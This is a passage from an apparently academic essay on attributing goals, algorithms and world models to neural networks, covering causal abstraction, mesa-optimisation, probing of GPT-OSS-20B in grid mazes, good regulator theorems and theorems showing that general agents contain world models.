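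The simple algorithm, which makes the two comparisons, disagrees with the network about those two pairs. A patched algorithm with the extra clause "count worried and surprised as a match" agrees with the network every time. If we require a perfect match, the network implements the patched algorithm and never makes a mistake. An approximate version of causal abstraction lets us measure how closely the network implements the simple algorithm, but it doesn't explain why the two exceptions are errors rather than part of the network's method.

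We might prefer the simple algorithm because, as Geiger and colleagues suggest, simpler descriptions may generally be more useful for prediction. For this network, however, the patched algorithm predicts better, since it gets the two exceptional pairs right and otherwise makes the same predictions. The simple algorithm is more likely to be useful for predicting other networks that learn the same task, which may have different exceptions or none.

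The simplicity of a description also can't determine which outputs are errors. If a network ignores the faces and answers yes whenever the shapes match, "it compares the shapes" is a very simple and perfectly accurate description. By that standard, the network makes no mistakes. Yet if half the pairs of faces match, it gets half the questions wrong, and we can say so only because we already know what the task is.

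Geiger and colleagues also suggest, citing the philosopher Cameron Buckner, that a system may correct itself towards the simple algorithm. Two children might both confuse worried and surprised faces. One notices when an answer turns out badly, looks more carefully next time and gradually stops confusing them, while the other never changes. The first child is moving towards the simple algorithm as an ideal, so it makes sense to say that this child follows it imperfectly. It is less clear what makes the second child's answers errors, apart from our own view of the task.

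This works well for systems that are still learning, but researchers usually freeze a network's weights before they study it. The same answer would then count as an error during training but not afterwards, unless we let the history of correction set the standard. Correction can also lead away from the simple algorithm. If the people who labelled the training examples confused worried and surprised faces, training would push the network towards the patched algorithm. Anyone who wanted the faces compared properly would then judge its answers wrong, even though they were right by the standard of its training.

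The patched algorithm better describes the steps the network goes through now. Saying that the network follows the simple algorithm with one mistake adds a claim about what the network is for or how correction would change it. That claim may also be true, and we need it to say that the network's state misrepresents the two faces as matching.

### When the goal is part of the description

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes a system's purpose, which is what it was designed or trained to do, from its goal, which is what it pursues. The paper's example is a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle, though it would be odd to say that the cap is trying to. The paper defines an *optimiser* as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score highly on an objective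 explicitly represented inside the system. A program that scores routes through a maze and takes the best one is an optimiser, but a bottle cap isn't, even though a person searched for a good design for it.

On this definition, "this system maximises *X*" is a claim about the algorithm the system implements. The definition partly restores the strict view that a system must represent what it follows, because it requires the system to represent the objective. The system need not represent the rules of the search, which could be wired in.

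Hubinger and colleagues contrast this with a system's *behavioural objective*, the objective someone would attribute to it if they knew its behaviour perfectly. Even a brick has one, because we can invent an objective that gives 1 for doing exactly what the brick does and 0 for anything else. Like the patched algorithm, this objective fits the behaviour perfectly, but we learn nothing new about the brick from it.

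Their less trivial example is an agent that learns to find the door in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward throughout training. If we then put the agent in a maze with a blue door and a red object that isn't a door, its behaviour can show which objective fits better, but less easily whether the agent represents either one. An agent that heads for the red object might be comparing routes, or it might just have a habit of turning towards red things.

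In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Hubinger called the definition "very mechanistic" and mentioned a different approach, Dennett's *intentional stance*, which predicts a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and goals. If the predictions work well enough, Dennett is willing to say that the system has those beliefs and goals. The mechanistic definition has the advantage of explaining why an agent might keep pursuing its objective in unfamiliar situations, since the agent calculates its actions from that objective. But Hubinger and colleagues admit that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for behaviour that coherently pursues one objective. A system that relied on enough good habits instead of search might look just as purposeful.

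Behavioural tests also have to distinguish a lack of ability from a lack of effort. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) does this by estimating a model's abilities from its performance on parts of a task, then measuring how far it uses them in the whole task. Suppose a model can take many measurements and average them, but takes only one when a larger task needs an accurate estimate. It would score low for goal-directedness, while a less capable model that did everything it could would score high. This is a sensible way to compare models, and it doesn't show where or how a model stores its goal.

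### Looking for a goal inside an agent

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies both the behaviour and the activations of GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model. The model received a square grid as text, showing walls, its own position and a goal square, and chose one step at a time. The researchers made ten random grids for each of thirty combinations of size and wall density, and ran the model ten times on each grid. They counted a step as right if it lay on a shortest route to the goal.

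About 97% of the model's steps were right on grids seven squares wide, and 79% on grids fifteen squares wide. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model probably wasn't relying on a habit such as heading for one corner.

In other grids, the model had to fetch a key to open a door blocking its way, and it always reached the goal. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong steps took it towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned to associate keys with progress in games. From behaviour alone, we could say that the model wants to reach the goal square and has a weak desire for keys, or that it wants only to reach the square and is distracted by keys. As with the worried and surprised faces, the choice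 depends on which steps we treat as errors.

The researchers then trained a probe to identify what was in each square of the grid from the model's activations just before the model began its written reasoning. The probe got about 70% of squares right. It was poor at finding walls, but its predicted position for the goal was on average less than two steps from the true one, even on the largest grids.

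The researchers used these decoded maps to check whether the model's wrong steps would have been right if the grid had matched its activations, and about 58% would have been. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures come from an imprecise representation of the grid rather than from a lack of goal-directedness. This is plausible, but a step can also be right on the decoded map by luck, since an open grid often has two equally good directions. The real grid also fit the model's behaviour better overall, with about 87% of steps right on the real grid and 82.5% right on the decoded one. The decoded maps did better when the researchers allowed for several possible positions of the model and the goal, but this also makes it easier for a step to count as right.

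Another probe predicted the model's next ten steps at once. Before the model reasoned, the probe got the first step right 41.5% of the time and the first five all right 7.3% of the time, while random guesses would score 25% and 0.1%. After the model reasoned, the probe got the first step right 66.5% of the time but did worse on sequences of five or more steps. The activations therefore seem to contain some information about a route, but these results don't show that the model found the route by scoring alternatives, which Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires.

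The evidence that the model uses the decoded map is weaker still. In preliminary experiments, Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's activations with activations from a run in which the goal or the model's position was different. This changed the model's choices only when they replaced every layer at once, either at the words describing the grid or just before the model answered. Replacing every layer at the grid description is much like giving the model a new grid. Changing a single layer at the kind of position where the probe had read the map had no effect. So the activations meet Harding's information condition, but these experiments don't establish that they meet the use condition. The model could also know where the goal square is without having it as an objective, especially when the prompt gives its location.

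### What success reveals about the inside

Another approach is to prove that any system that succeeds at certain tasks must contain a particular structure. Conant and Ashby (1970) tried to show in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it.

Take a controller that heats a room. Let *S* be the weather, *R* what the controller does and *Z* the resulting temperature, which depends only on *S* and *R*. Conant and Ashby assume that each kind of weather has a fixed probability, and they define successful regulation as making *Z* as predictable as possible. (Formally, the controller minimises the entropy of *Z*.) Suppose that in cold weather the controller sometimes turns the heating on and sometimes leaves it off, with different results. It could make the temperature more predictable by always choosing the response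 that leads to the more common temperature. The best controller therefore never lets the same weather lead to two different temperatures. If several responses lead to the same temperature, it may as well stick to one of them. So the simplest of the best controllers always responds to the same weather in the same way:

*R* = *h*(*S*).

Conant and Ashby's theorem counts a regulator as a "model" of the system whenever this function *h* exists. The post *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* objects that even a regulator that just copies the system's state would count, and that the proof assumes the regulator can see the state directly. Conant and Ashby accept that regulators that aren't models may do equally well, though they call these "unnecessarily complex". Their measure of success also leaves out what the controller is for, so a controller that always kept the room at 5 degrees would do as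 well as one that always kept it at 20.

The post also gives conditions under which a regulator must store a model. For example, a forecaster might study the morning sky, write the shortest note that will guide an afternoon bet on rain, and forget everything else. If the bet could be offered at any odds, the note must record the exact probability of rain, because any two probabilities would call for different decisions at some odds. A note of whether to bet on rain would be enough if the forecaster knew in advance that the odds would be even. More generally, the post proves that the stored state must be equivalent to a full set of probabilities for the system's possible states. This result describes something inside the regulator, but it requires the regulator to make perfect decisions and waste no memory. Trained networks are unlikely to meet either condition exactly.

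In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) instead treat the model as an observer's interpretation. They prove that whenever an agent can keep itself and its surroundings within a set of good states, an observer can interpret its inner states as beliefs about the surroundings that the agent updates as it senses them. The observer chooses which states are good, and another observer might attribute different goals and beliefs to the same agent. The beliefs can also be trivial. For example, a device with only one inner state could have only one belief, which would never change. Virgo and colleagues add that the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real features of the system, much as Dennett says of patterns in behaviour.

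### Agents and world models

More recent theorems assume much more about the agent, which lets us infer much more from its behavior. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent whose decision doesn't affect the circumstances that determine its success. A doctor who sorts patients by risk is roughly in this position. They assume that the best decision depends on the circumstances, and that the agent makes the best decision after any of a large family of changes to them, knowing which change has occurred. They prove that, in almost all such cases, one can work out from the agent's decisions the causes and probabilities of everything that affects its success.

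For example, suppose an agent scores a point for carrying an umbrella on a wet day or leaving it at home on a dry one. The chance of rain is *p*. We tell the agent that a machine will prevent any rain with probability *q*, which reduces the chance of rain to (1 − *q*)*p*. The best decision changes when

(1 − *q*)*p* = ½.

If the agent stops carrying the umbrella when *q* rises above 0.375, then *p* must be 0.8. In their proof, Richens and Everitt find many such switching points and combine them to recover a model. If the agent's decisions are only close to optimal, the recovered model is approximate.

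Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related result for agents that act over many steps. They assume the following:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The probabilities governing the environment never change.
- The agent can observe the whole state, has at least two actions and doesn't choose at random.
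- For every goal made up of at most *n* successive sub-goals, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

Let *P* be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Richens and colleagues show how to estimate it from the agent's choices, with an error of at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) ÷ ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

If *P* is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 when *n* is 101 and about 0.02 when *n* is 1,001. So an agent that can manage longer sequences of sub-goals must reflect the environment's probabilities more accurately.

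The method gives the agent a choice between two goals. Suppose a lever sometimes opens a hatch. The agent can press a left button and try to get at most *k* openings in a hundred pulls, or press a right button and try to get more than *k*. A competent agent will choose the goal it is more likely to achieve. If it switches from right to left when *k* reaches about 70, the lever opens the hatch about 70% of the time.

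The argument doesn't work for agents that pursue only the immediate results of their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect choices by such an agent need not reveal anything about the probabilities. They also recovered good models from agents that fell well short of the theorem's assumptions. In an artificial environment with twenty states, these agents failed completely at some goals, but the average error of the recovered probabilities was low, and it fell as the agents became able to handle longer sequences.

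*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random or can't observe everything. For random agents, δ must be less than ½ and the guaranteed accuracy is somewhat worse. Cifuentes also shows that an agent has to be competent at far fewer goals than the original theorem required.

These theorems prove more than older results about rational choice, such as Leonard Savage's. Savage showed that someone whose choices meet certain conditions acts *as if* they had particular beliefs and were maximising some measure of value. Richens and colleagues point out that we may be able to attribute beliefs in this way even to an agent that chooses at random. Their procedure recovers the environment's true probabilities, so a competent agent's choices must depend on how its environment works.

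It is a further question whether the agent contains a model in a form that it uses. Geiger and colleagues object that theorems of this kind, including Richens and Everitt's, put no restriction on the mapping from the agent to the model and don't establish how the agent represents anything. If any mapping is allowed, the model could be as artificial as the ones that unrestricted alignment maps can find in a network. This objection is less damaging to the 2025 theorem in one respect, because Richens and colleagues use the same procedure for every agent, so nobody can adjust it to produce a preferred answer.

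But the procedure uses only the agent's choices among many hypothetical goals, not its internal states. Suppose an agent worked like Block's conversation machine, with an enormous table that listed a good action for every goal and situation. It would meet the theorem's conditions, and the procedure would recover the right probabilities from it. Yet no entry would contain a probability, and the agent would never predict anything. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they have proved only that the model is encoded in the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions), not that the agent uses it to plan.

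Even if an agent uses its model, the recovered probabilities don't identify its algorithm. A controller could predict a spacecraft's path from Newton's law or by continuing an ellipse, and the probabilities would be the same. To find out how an agent reaches its choices, an experimenter has to intervene on it. With the lever, that would mean finding a state that seems to hold the 70%, changing it to 40%, and checking whether the agent now switches buttons when *k* is about 40.
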